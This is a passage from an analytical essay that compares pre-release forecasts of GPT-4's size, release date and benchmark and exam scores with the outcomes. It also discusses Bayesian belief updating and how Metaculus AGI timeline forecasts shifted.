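If Hotz's numbers are right, GPT-4 has 1.76 trillion parameters in total. Assuming for illustration that it uses two of its eight experts for each token, 440 billion of those are active. The formula for training compute counts only active parameters, so Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough to train on about 8 trillion tokens. That is 18 tokens per active parameter, close to the ratio DeepMind recommended. With the same compute, a dense model with 1.76 trillion parameters could have trained on only 2 trillion tokens, or 1.1 per parameter. That is lower than even the 1.7 of GPT-3, which was trained on too little text for its size.

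This makes the leaked design believable, since a competent developer with that much compute would have built roughly the same thing. But it doesn't independently confirm the leak, because OpenAI never published its hardware or training time either, so the compute estimate also relies on leaked information.

This also helps explain the commenters' calculations. The second, about 400 billion, was an estimate of the active count and is close to the 440 billion in the example. The first wrongly assumed that GPT-4 had to fit on one machine. At two bytes per parameter, 1.76 trillion parameters fill the memory of at least 44 A100 chips, so OpenAI would have had to spread each copy over several machines. The same commenter raised that possibility later in the discussion.

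Even Hotz's total may be too high. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model often share the rest of the network, and if the 220 billion parameters include a shared part, multiplying by eight counts that part eight times.

### Who was closest, if the leak is right

The table assumes a total of 1.8 trillion parameters. It gives both the difference and the ratio, but the ratio is more informative for parameter counts.

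| Baseline | Date made | Predicted parameters | Signed surprise | Outcome ÷ prediction | Percentile of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, first question | July 2020 to July 2021 | 3.6 trillion (median) | −1.8 trillion | 0.5 | between 25 and 50 |
| Feldman, and later the viral pictures | August 2021 to early 2023 | 100 trillion | −98.2 trillion | 0.018 | no distribution given |
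| McAleese | February 2023 | 175 billion | +1.6 trillion | 10 | no distribution given |
| Metaculus users, second question, final forecast | by January 2025 | 1.77 trillion (median) | +0.03 trillion | 1.02 | between 50 and 75 |

The last row measures only how well forecasters had read the leaks. Among the real predictions, the crowd forecast from 2020 and 2021 was the closest, and 1.8 trillion is inside its interquartile range, at about the 31st percentile if we interpolate on a log scale. If Semafor's 1 trillion were right, the outcome would be below that range, the crowd would have been too high by a factor of 3.6, and McAleese would have been too low by a factor of almost six. The viral figure is far off in either case.

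Oddly, McAleese, who had Altman's hint, did worse than forecasters who had only the sizes of earlier models. Altman may have been thinking of the size of a single expert, which was 220 billion parameters according to the leak, only a quarter more than GPT-3. OpenAI may also have changed its plans after September 2021, as it evidently did about image input, or the notes from the meetup may have left out a qualification. The hint was accurate about compute, which rose almost 70-fold from GPT-3 if Epoch AI's estimate is right.

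McAleese's error was also smaller than the table suggests. His formula was for dense models, so the number of active parameters is the fairer comparison. His forecast was too low by a factor of two and a half compared with the 440 billion active parameters in the example.

### Size and ability

The people who shared the circles assumed that more parameters made a model more capable. That had been a good assumption from GPT-1 to GPT-3, when OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters to 175 billion in two years and each was far better than the last. But *Trillions of Parameters*, a review of 2021's largest models, shows that the link between size and ability was already weakening that year. Google's Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion parameters, and WuDao 2.0, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had 1.75 trillion. WuDao came out nearly two years before GPT-4 and was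 almost exactly as large as the leaked figure for GPT-4, but it isn't remembered as a rival.

After GPT-4, the trend toward larger models reversed for a while. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, has a published size of 70 billion parameters. Erdil reported in December 2024 that it scored better overall than the original GPT-4, which is about 26 times larger if the leak is right. For closed models, he had to estimate the size from their speed and price. GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4, produced 100 to 150 tokens per second and cost $10 per million tokens, a sixth of GPT-4's price. He estimated that it had around 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two.

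Erdil gives several reasons for the change. Once hundreds of millions of people were using these models, the cost of running them began to matter as much as the cost of training them. Training a smaller model on far more text than DeepMind's ratio implies then saves money, because the extra training is a one-time expense and every answer costs less to produce. Developers also learned to train small models on the output of large ones (distillation). Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer must also produce tokens quickly, which again favors a smaller model. He did not expect sizes to keep shrinking, and thought the next generation would probably be as large as GPT-4 or slightly larger.

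Altman had compared the interest in parameter counts with the "gigahertz race" of the 1990s and 2000s, when computer makers advertised the clock speed of their processors. (The Singju Post's transcript attributes these lines to Fridman, but they answer Fridman's own question and refer to OpenAI as "we".) Altman said few people now know their phone's clock speed because they care about what the phone can do. He attributed GPT-4's improvement to hundreds of small advances in data, training and design that multiplied together.

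The Hotz leak disappointed Romero. He wrote that a mixture of smaller models was "hardly a breakthrough" and "underwhelming" after a three-year wait. His objection was only to how GPT-4 was built, and three months after its release he still considered it the best language model in existence.

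## Critics' predictions, a wager and a puzzle market

Unlike the forecasts of GPT-4's size, many predictions about its abilities didn't include numbers, and others concerned a single exam or riddle. Some expected too little and others too much, as with the size forecasts. An economist who doubted AI greatly underestimated GPT-4, while traders on Manifold expected it to solve a probability puzzle that it got wrong. One prominent critic's predictions were mostly correct, partly because they were safe ones to make.

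### Marcus's seven predictions

Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur who has long criticized language models, published "seven dark predictions" about GPT-4 on Christmas Day 2022, in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4* (2022). Several people he knew had tried the model, and all were impressed. He guaranteed that "minds will be blown", but he had also heard rumors that its design was essentially the same as GPT-3's. If so, he argued, it would still lack an internal model of how the world works, and the old faults would become apparent once the excitement had passed.

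| Marcus's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1. It will make foolish errors that are hard to anticipate. | It did, but he gave no error rate. |
| 2. Its reasoning will be unreliable, especially on longer problems, and it won't give trustworthy medical advice. | Broadly right on hard problems. GPT-4 failed almost all of the hard Leetcode tasks. |
| 3. It will still often make things up, and others will eventually copy much of it without its safeguards. | It made things up less often than GPT-3.5. Open models later matched it. |
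| 4. Programmers won't be able to connect its output reliably to other software. | Doubtful. Many soon did connect it, with some failures. |
| 5. It won't be an artificial general intelligence. Unaided, it won't drive a car reliably or beat Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy. | Right on general intelligence, by most definitions. |
| 6. Getting AI to follow human values will remain an unsolved problem, and examples of hidden bias will appear within months. | Right on the unsolved problem. |
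| 7. Language models will be only part of the route to general intelligence, and the field's focus will shift within a decade. | Not due until the end of 2032. |

The fifth prediction contains the clearest tests, but few informed people would have bet against it. Altman said the following month that OpenAI had no such system. The fourth was riskier. Nine days after the release, OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' online services. Marcus didn't say how often a connection could fail and still count as reliable, so it is unclear whether plugins refute his prediction.

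The third prediction has the same problem. GPT-4 improved on OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, but its fabrications could still fairly be called "common". The prediction might have held whether the model made up one answer in five or one in fifty. Marcus also gave no probabilities, so readers can't tell which of his seven predictions he was surest about.

In *Review of past predictions* (Marcus, 2025), Marcus wrote that his seven predictions had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024, with the last still pending. For *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*, he took his old essay, replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" throughout and trimmed a few lines. He added, "I was right on the money then". He may well have been, but because the predictions also fit much better models, they can't show whether GPT-4 was better or worse than expected.

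An earlier dispute shows how hard such predictions can be to disprove. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had pointed out that later models fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's published lists. In a passage Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Marcus granted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. On that view, each new mistake supports him, while a corrected example is hardly evidence against him. Marcus had allowed for such corrections before GPT-4 came out, though, since he stated in his second prediction that it would solve many of the individual items in earlier tests.

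Readers could also take the essay as hype. Marcus had written that GPT-4 was "going to be a monster", and The Decoder covered his warnings under the headline *ChatGPT is just a taste of a "monster" GPT-4 says Gary Marcus*.

### Caplan's exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, had a more specific reason for doubt. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT the midterm his labor economics students had taken the previous autumn. It scored 31 out of 100, a D, and in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* he compared it to a very weak student.

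Matthew Barnett, who had opened the 2021 Metaculus question on GPT-4's release date, thought a D was remarkable for a computer program and challenged him to a bet. Caplan (2023), in *AI Bet!*, set out the terms:

- By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each.
- Caplan will grade the answers as if a student had written them.
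- If the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the six, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise Barnett owes Caplan $500, which he paid in advance.
- If Barnett thinks an exam or its grading was unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can replace that exam with an older one.

Caplan argued from the base rate for new technologies. He thought that at least 95% of them grossly overpromise and underdeliver. One reader objected that anyone who relies on this rule will be right 95% of the time but miss every technology that matters until it is obvious. The rule is a sensible starting point, but Caplan seems to have given little weight to how fast language models had been improving.

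Two months later a reader ran the same exam through GPT-4. It scored 73, an A, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan reported the result "to my surprise and no small dismay". He wrote that he wouldn't have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in three years and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. A C on his scale was 35 to 44 points, so GPT-4 scored 29 to 38 points more than a C.

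He wrote the expectation down only after seeing the result, which makes it a weaker baseline than a dated forecast. But it is consistent with the bet. If an AI in 2029 had a 50% chance of an A on each exam, and the exams were independent, its chance of at least five A's out of six would be

(6 + 1)/2⁶ = 7/64 ≈ 11%

Caplan would then have been about 89% likely to win. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because an AI that does well on one of his exams will probably do well on the others. After GPT-4's result on one midterm, he put his chance of winning at 10% to 15%, which by the same calculation means about a 90% chance of an A on each exam.

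Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his January blog post, which contained the model answers, but friends assured him that OpenAI had added no new training data. A new exam was a better check. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, from April, he gave it 74 out of 90, and 50 was enough for an A.

Barnett had also run the first exam. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* he gave GPT-4 66, a lower grade than Caplan's, although he had bet on the AI. Scores on individual questions could differ widely between the two runs. One question asked whether evidence of severe flaws in the credit market would make a selfish person more inclined to stay in education. Caplan's answer is that it would, because students who can't borrow pass up profitable education. GPT-4 answered "false" in Caplan's run and got 4 points out of 10, but answered "true" in Barnett's and got all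 10. In both runs it failed a basic question about supply and demand, answering that mechanics' wages need not rise if licensing reduces the number of mechanics without improving their work.

By contrast, Steven Landsburg of the University of Rochester, whose writing on immigration Caplan had used for one of his questions, reported in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* that GPT-4 had scored 4 out of 90 on questions from his recent finals. ChatGPT had scored zero. Landsburg and Caplan were both grading undergraduate economics that spring, so "good enough for an economics exam" would have been a useless prediction without naming the exam, as Caplan and Barnett had done.

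The bet runs until 2029, and Caplan did not concede in 2023. Manifold traders later gave him a 7% chance of winning, apparently in early 2025. That figure comes from a list of related questions on the page for *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?*, which covers a different wager. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu had bet on slower progress, and traders gave them a 2% chance of winning the version that runs to 2030, so Barnett had underestimated AI too.

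### The Monty Fall puzzle

The traders who made the opposite mistake were betting on a variation of the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a player chooses one of three doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door to reveal a goat and lets the player switch. Switching wins two times out of three.

In the Monty Fall version, the host doesn't know where the car is. He trips and knocks open a door that happens to have a goat behind it. Now switching makes no difference.

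To see why, imagine 600 games in which the player picks door 1 and the car is behind each door 200 times. When the car is behind door 1, a host who knows where it is chooses at random between two goats, so he opens door 3 in about 100 of those games. When the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3 in all 200 games. The car is therefore behind door 2 in 200 of the 300 games in which he opens door 3.

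A host who falls at random against door 2 or door 3 hits door 3 in 100 games for each position of the car. In the 100 games with the car behind door 3, he reveals it, which didn't happen here. That leaves 100 games for each of the two closed doors, so each has a one-half chance of having the car behind it.

Manifold had a popular market on whether GPT-4 would get this puzzle right. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, written by a Manifold employee, says the price rose so steadily that it might have been the most consistent upward trend ever seen on the site. Then GPT-4 got the puzzle wrong, and the market "failed in spectacular fashion". The article's text gives no price for this market, so the size of the miss is unclear.

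The traders' evidence looked good. Bing's chatbot, which was already running an early version of GPT-4, had solved the puzzle in its "precise" mode, and many people assumed that GPT-4 would be more powerful than Bing. But the traders had seen the model succeed under one set of conditions and were betting on how it would do under another. After the release, people who asked GPT-4 repeatedly reported no correct answers in seven tries and none in ten. One commenter, however, got a correct answer every time by asking the model whether it was sure.

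Such a second chance wouldn't have counted in the successor market, LeoSpitz's *Will GPT-5 get the Monty Fall problem correct?*, which accepts only the first answer its creator receives. The price there was 75% at one point and later 91%. Some traders called the question badly worded, wrongly arguing that it leaves the original puzzle unchanged because the host can't fall against the player's own door. The puzzle does change, as the 600 games show, because he could have revealed the car. If traders disagree about the answer, the price partly reflects their doubts about the puzzle as well as the model.

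A single riddle is also a poor measure of ability. In one trader's later tests, Cohere's Command R+ model was right ten times out of ten. Another trader got the right verdict from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in four tries out of five, and all four would have counted as successes in the market, even though the model gave the wrong probabilities every time.

### The bar exam, scored again

Nobody disputed that GPT-4 had failed the Monty Fall puzzle, but its best-known success, a simulated bar exam score around the 90th percentile, turned out to be less certain.

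In December 2022, after GPT-3.5 nearly passed the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, the lawyers who ran the test, wrote that a model might pass that part within 18 months. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4 passed the whole exam with about 297 points out of 400. OpenAI announced the result three months after the prediction.

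Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, accepted the score for the sake of argument and asked who the other 90% were. The figure matched percentile charts from the February bar exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have failed it the previous July, and they score much lower. Illinois's pass rate was 43% in one recent February and 68% in July. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, compared the same result with other groups:

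| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates, because the exam's organizers don't publish full score distributions. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve around the official first-timers' average, and worked out its width from New York's pass rate. By his figures, 62% of first-timers scored below GPT-4, and about 31% scored below 270, the usual pass mark. Among the 69% who passed, the share below GPT-4 was therefore

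(62 − 31)/69 ≈ 45%

His abstract gives 48%, but the calculation supports the lower figure.

Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice section and got almost the same accuracy, 75.6% against the original 75.7%. The wording of the prompt made more difference, as GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% when given worked examples. He had more doubts about the essays, which Katz's team had graded without the official scoring guide or graders trained for the exam, and initially without hiding which answers came from the model. The team reply in their paper that they graded conservatively and that outside lawyers who saw samples gave marks at least as high.

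Katz and Bommarito rejected the lower percentile and stood by the 90th, which they considered conservative, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They said they had left GPT-4's high essay scores out of the percentile and had compared the model with people who took the exam before the pandemic, when students were probably better prepared. Neither point addresses the objection that February is an unusual month for the exam, and Martínez's July comparison is the fairer one.

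GPT-4 did pass. No state that uses the exam requires more than 273 points, so even a considerably lower essay mark would have been enough. But the percentile affects how surprising the result was. A 2022 forecast that GPT-4 would match the median person in the comparison group would have been about 40 percentile points too low if that group is February's test-takers, but 5 points too high if it is first-timers who passed.

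### "Sparks" of general intelligence

The boldest early assessment came from Microsoft's research division, where Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) eight days after the release. They had experimented for months with an early version of GPT-4, preferring new and unusual tasks to standard tests, which the model might have seen in training. In one task, they asked it to write code that would draw a unicorn, although this version had been trained only on text. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early but incomplete artificial general intelligence.

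This hardly conflicts with Marcus's fifth prediction, though it sounds like the opposite. Marcus had said GPT-4 wouldn't be a general intelligence, and Microsoft's researchers called it an incomplete one. They also described some of the faults he had expected, including invented facts and trouble planning ahead. Nobody had agreed in advance on what would count as a "spark", so the paper can't show whether GPT-4 exceeded expectations.

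Marcus objected that other scientists couldn't test the claim without access to the training data. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that big companies were using the format of a research paper for publicity. The researchers admitted their approach was somewhat subjective and informal. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the experiments on the same model, because OpenAI had changed it before the release. Caplan's two midterms were a much narrower test, but he published the questions, GPT-4's answers and his reasons for each grade, and his readers promptly argued with them.

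## Why the same release surprised people in opposite directions

The table lists the main predictions about GPT-4. A plus sign means the outcome was higher than predicted or, for a date, later. Where someone gave a single figure without probabilities, the table uses it in place of the median.

| Baseline | Quantity | Date made | Median or single figure | Outcome | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
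| Metaculus users | Announcement date | June to September 2021 | 21 August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | + |
| Rumor | Release date | Late 2022 | Early 2023 | 14 March 2023 | None |
| Metaculus users, as read by McAleese | Release date | February 2023 | May 2023 | 14 March 2023 | − |
| Metaculus users | Parameters | July 2020 to July 2021 | 3.6 trillion | 1.8 trillion, if the leak is right | − |
| Feldman, then the viral pictures | Parameters | August 2021 to early 2023 | 100 trillion | 1.8 trillion, if the leak is right | − |
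| McAleese | Parameters | February 2023 | 175 billion | 1.8 trillion, if the leak is right | + |
| Hypermind | Best MMLU score by June 2023 | July 2022 | 72.5% | 86.4% | + |
| Steinhardt | Best MMLU score by June 2023 | July 2022 | 82% | 86.4% | + |
| McAleese | GPT-4's MMLU score | February 2023 | 78.9% | 86.4% | + |
| Hypermind | Best MATH score by June 2023 | August 2021 | 21% | 69.6% | + |
| Hypermind | Best MATH score by June 2023 | July 2022 | 64.1% | 69.6% | + |
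| Steinhardt | Best MATH score by June 2023 | July 2022 | 73% | 69.6% | − |
| Caplan | Score on his midterm in 2023 | March 2023, after the result | C (35 to 44) | 73 | + |

GPT-4 exceeded some predictions and fell short of others. This is partly a matter of definition, because whether a result is surprisingly high or low depends on the median prediction it is compared with. It matters more whether people's actual expectations for the same quantity fell on both sides of the result, and for MMLU they didn't. Every forecast of that score in the table was too low, whether it came from a crowd, a professor or a formula.

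### Comparing careful forecasts with rumor

To check whether GPT-4 beat the careful forecasts and fell short of the hype, we need both kinds of prediction about the same quantity. Both are on record only for the release date and the number of parameters.

The rumor about GPT-4's release date was right. Careful forecasts made in 2021 put the release too early, and those made in February 2023 put it too late, so the common summary is wrong about the timing.

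Careful forecasts of GPT-4's size missed in both directions. McAleese's figure was too low, while the viral figure was too high by a factor of 56. But the Metaculus crowd of 2020 and 2021 was also careful, and its median was too high by a factor of 2.

The summary looks tidier than this because people usually compare the test-score forecasts with the rumor about parameter count. That comparison switches from test scores to model size, as well as from one group's expectations to another's. A model that is smaller than one group expected and scores higher than another group expected may just be efficient rather than a mixed success.

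### One person with two baselines

Whether a release disappoints someone can depend on when they formed the expectation they compare it with. *GPT-4: What we (I) know about it*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after the release, argued that progress was continuing without slowing. A commenter called hold_my_fish disagreed. After yearly releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the commenter had expected GPT-4 in 2021, and thought it underperformed by that standard. But apart from the image input, it was "pretty close" to what the commenter had expected in the last days before the release.

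Another commenter, gwern, who has written a great deal about scaling neural networks, made a similar comparison for ability. Gwern thought GPT-4 looked like the obvious follow-up that someone might have predicted in May 2020, just after GPT-3. Other laboratories then published so much that a prediction made in February 2022, around when gwern guessed GPT-4's training had begun, would have looked different. Gwern suspected either a major advance that OpenAI had not disclosed or a costly failure, perhaps with a mixture of experts.

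Gwern's later baseline was harder to meet, whereas on MATH the 2022 forecasts were much more accurate than the 2021 ones. But Gwern gave only an impression, without a number, based on one day's news, and both commenters described their earlier expectations from memory.

Hold_my_fish also reasoned that if the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about as big as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 but took three years instead of one, progress had slowed to a third of its former pace. The post's author objected that the choice of measure matters a great deal, and hold_my_fish largely agreed.

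GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Progress appears to slow when measured in points gained, which fell from 26.1 to 16.4, but to speed up when measured by the percentage reduction in wrong answers, which rose from 47% to 55%. The choice of measure is less likely to change whether a result beat its forecast. GPT-4's score of 86.4% is better than a forecast of 82%, and so is its error rate of 13.6% compared with the forecast's 18%.

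One person can even hold two baselines at once. In May 2023 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote that the latest language models were not very surprising given his explicit beliefs, because he had expected fast improvement. But when he first used one, he reacted at a gut level as if he had only just learned that the technology was the "real deal". Someone in his position could honestly have said that GPT-4 was better than expected, or that it wasn't.

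### Surprise and changes of belief

People who call GPT-4 surprising may mean that it was better or worse than they expected, that they had thought such a model unlikely, or that it changed their minds about AI. These meanings are easy to confuse, but one can be true without the others.

How improbable an outcome was doesn't indicate whether it was above or below the forecast median. GPT-4's MMLU score was at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, so he had given a 34% chance to a score at least that high. He had given a 68% chance to a miss at least that far from his median, in percentile terms, in either direction. The leaked parameter count was at about the 31st percentile of the first Metaculus crowd's forecast, which gives 62% by the same calculation. The MMLU score was above the median and the parameter count was below it, but neither miss was unusual. By contrast, Epoch AI's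 estimate of training compute was at about the 95th percentile of McAleese's forecast, which gives only 10%.

The direction in which a belief should move is a separate matter again. It depends on what a person thought the outcome would show, and a rule of probability called conservation of expected evidence limits it:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. The left side is the probability someone gives H today. The right side is the average of the probabilities they would give H after learning whether E turned up, weighted by how likely they think each result is. The two sides are equal because H can only be true along with E or without it. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow, on average, has a reason to be more confident today.

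It would be a mistake to conclude that nobody can predict which way they will change their mind. Carlsmith gives the example of a man who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. He has a 99% chance of becoming slightly more confident, by one percentage point, and a 1% chance of losing all 99 points. The direction is almost certain, but the average change is zero:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0

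### Two readers of the same news

In an invented example, Ada and Ben are waiting for GPT-4. Both think there is a 50% chance that AI progress is fast, and a 35% chance that the new model will be about as good as GPT-4 turned out to be. They disagree about what such a model would imply about the speed of progress.

Ada gives a model like GPT-4 a 50% chance if progress is fast and a 20% chance if progress is slow, because she thinks slow progress would probably produce something barely better than ChatGPT. Ben has seen the pictures of circles and thinks fast progress would produce something far more powerful, so he gives a model like GPT-4 a 10% chance if progress is fast and a 60% chance if it is slow.

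To see what follows, imagine 200 equally likely cases, with fast progress in 100 of them and slow progress in the other 100.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, model like GPT-4 | 50 | 10 |
| Slow progress, model like GPT-4 | 20 | 60 |
| Fast progress, some other model | 50 | 90 |
| Slow progress, some other model | 80 | 40 |
| Chance of fast progress after a model like GPT-4 | 50/70 = 71% | 10/70 = 14% |
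| Chance of fast progress after some other model | 50/130 = 38% | 90/130 = 69% |

Ada and Ben both give fast progress a 50% probability, and they agree on how likely OpenAI is to release GPT-4. After the release, Ada's probability of fast progress rises to 71% and Ben's falls to 14%.

Both of them obey the rule. Before the release, the averages of their possible later beliefs were

Ada: 0.35 × 71.4% + 0.65 × 38.5% = 50%

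Ben: 0.35 × 14.3% + 0.65 × 69.2% = 50%

So Ada and Ben can both be rational even though their views moved apart. But to be rational, Ada would have had to become less confident in fast progress if OpenAI had released some other kind of model, and Ben more confident. A third person who would have taken any release as proof of fast progress learned nothing from GPT-4.

Researchers have looked for questions that divide real people in this way. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute project from April and May 2023, just after the release. It brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization, and 11 who were skeptical. The researchers call a question a "divergent crux" if they expect its answer to leave two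 people further apart than before. Ada and Ben's disagreement about GPT-4 is the extreme case, since they began with no gap.

The researchers also illustrate the rule with numbers. A worried participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks some informative event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the participant's estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by probability, these average 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.0%. The participant will therefore probably become slightly more worried, with a smaller chance of becoming much less worried.

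Over the eight weeks of the project, the worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' barely moved, from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was partly because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4's release. Carlsmith, by contrast, had noticed that many people became much more worried about that risk after trying the new models. Three people are too few to establish a trend, but their reason makes sense. GPT-4's release gave people evidence about what AI could do and, indirectly, about how society would respond, and these two kinds of evidence could push the same estimate in opposite directions.

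### Forecasts of advanced AI around the release

Metaculus has two long-running questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the easier one requires a single system that can, among other things, solve SAT math questions from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder one also requires the system to pass a two-hour test in which people try to expose it as a machine, and to assemble a car from instructions.

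The forecasts for both changed a lot between 2022 and 2023. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the figures for October 2022. Leong (2023), *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, gives those for 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release. The other two rows are from The Decoder.

| Date of the forecast | Median for weak AGI | Median for strong AGI |
|---|---|---|
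| Roughly spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 24 March 2023 | Around mid-2025 | Around 2033 |
| Some time after GPT-4's release | January 2026 | October 2031 |

Most of the change in AGI forecasts came before either ChatGPT or GPT-4 was released. The median for strong AGI moved about 17 years closer between spring and October 2022. It moved roughly another seven years closer in the five months to 24 March 2023, but both models came out in that period, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. For weak AGI, even more of the change came early, with the median moving about 14 years closer before October and two or three years closer after.

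In a narrower comparison in the LessWrong thread, Hold_my_fish read six Metaculus forecasts from before and after the release off their charts, and the post's author counted four that had moved to earlier dates. Reading charts by eye is imprecise, and Hold_my_fish chose which six questions to compare. The post's author also mentioned that Barnett had just conceded early on a bet against fast progress, but Barnett had changed his views some months before, partly because of ChatGPT.

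Gabe M, a commenter on Leong's post, fitted a straight line to the strong-AGI forecasts. The predicted date was getting earlier by about 5.5 years per calendar year, and if that continued, it would match the current date on 9 October 2025. Using only forecasts since the start of 2022, the predicted date was getting earlier by 16 years per year, and the match would come on 31 October 2023. Another reader, dsj, saw one steep drop in early 2022 followed by a nearly flat stretch in the same data, and remarked that the choice of line can decide the conclusion in advance.

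Conservation of expected evidence gives a further reason to distrust the line. If Metaculus users had expected their forecasts to keep falling by years at a time, they should have lowered them at once. (The rule applies exactly to probabilities, such as a 50% chance of strong AGI by 2040, but only approximately to median dates.) A long slide in one direction means that the news was surprising several times in a row, that people were slow to take in what they already knew, or that old forecasts weren't updated.

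The forecasts were also inconsistent with each other. A reader named Christopher King pointed out that on a third question Metaculus users expected superintelligence 42.6 months (about three and a half years) after weak AGI, while their medians for weak and strong AGI were about eight years apart. Together, these forecasts implausibly put superintelligence before strong AGI. Different groups of people answer different questions, and it would be unwise to attribute every shift in these medians to a particular release.

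### When a steady drift is reasonable

People can become steadily more worried, or steadily more convinced that AGI is close, without making a mistake. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. A woman in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. She has an 80% chance of passing that point without seeing a sign, which would raise her estimate to 10%. She is likely to become more worried even though she will probably survive.

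The size of such a drift is limited, in the boat example to two percentage points. In general, someone should give at most a 1-in-x chance to their probability ever reaching x times its current value. For example, a person at 1% who sees a 60% chance of later reaching 2% is inconsistent, because the average of their later beliefs is at least 0.6 × 2% = 1.2%, above their current 1%.

Caplan's bet is an example involving GPT-4. If his expectations before the release implied about an 11% chance that Barnett would win, and he put that chance at 85% to 90% afterwards, his estimate rose about eightfold. To be consistent, he could have given a rise that large at most a one in eight chance before the release. His dismay at the result suggests he would have given it less.

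Carlsmith thought that many people, including himself, had broken the limit. He illustrates the mistake with GPT-6, then still a distant prospect. A man gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". Thinking about it in the abstract, he puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. But if he actually met such a model, he would be frightened and say 50%. Had he used that number from the start, his overall estimate would have been

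0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Suppose someone raises his estimate of AI risk to 50% when GPT-6 arrives, and treats the change as a response to new evidence, even though the model is about what he expected. He has learned little from the release that he hadn't already predicted. That doesn't settle whether his earlier, calm estimate or his later, frightened one is better. Carlsmith mostly trusts the later self, who has seen more, but accepts that someone with a fear of flying shouldn't adopt the estimates of danger they will make on the plane.

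The better forecasts came within a few points of GPT-4's scores, yet people still called it a shock. This may be because people can't tell from a forecast of 82% on MMLU what a model with that score will be like to use.

### Objections to the comparison

Nobody measured what the people who saw the viral pictures believed, and someone may see or share a striking picture without taking the number seriously. Some readers seem to have discounted the hype heavily. One commenter on Leong's post wrote that before the public could try the models, AI news had the same breathless tone as cryptocurrency scams, and that only direct access showed the difference between GPT-4 and IBM's Watson, an earlier system that had disappointed. For a reader like that, exaggerated claims would have lowered expectations, and GPT-4 would have been a positive surprise. The minus sign in the table applies to the number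 Feldman gave and others repeated, and doesn't show that millions of people were let down.

It is also easy to choose a baseline after the event. A writer who wants GPT-4 to be a triumph can cite Hypermind's 72.5%, and one who wants a flop can cite the 100 trillion. Finding a miss on each side isn't even much of a discovery. Suppose that five forecasters work independently and each is as likely to be too high as too low. The chance that all five miss on the same side is

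2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16

so there will be misses in both directions about 94% of the time, without any hype. Real forecasters read the same news and make similar mistakes, so they miss together more often than this. That makes the run of low MMLU forecasts less remarkable as well.

Choosing a baseline after the release is less misleading when the forecast is dated and the writer also shows the other forecasts of the same quantity. Caplan's expectation of a C and the two baselines in the LessWrong comment are undated. The Metaculus, Hypermind and Steinhardt forecasts meet both conditions, although someone still has to choose which of them to quote.

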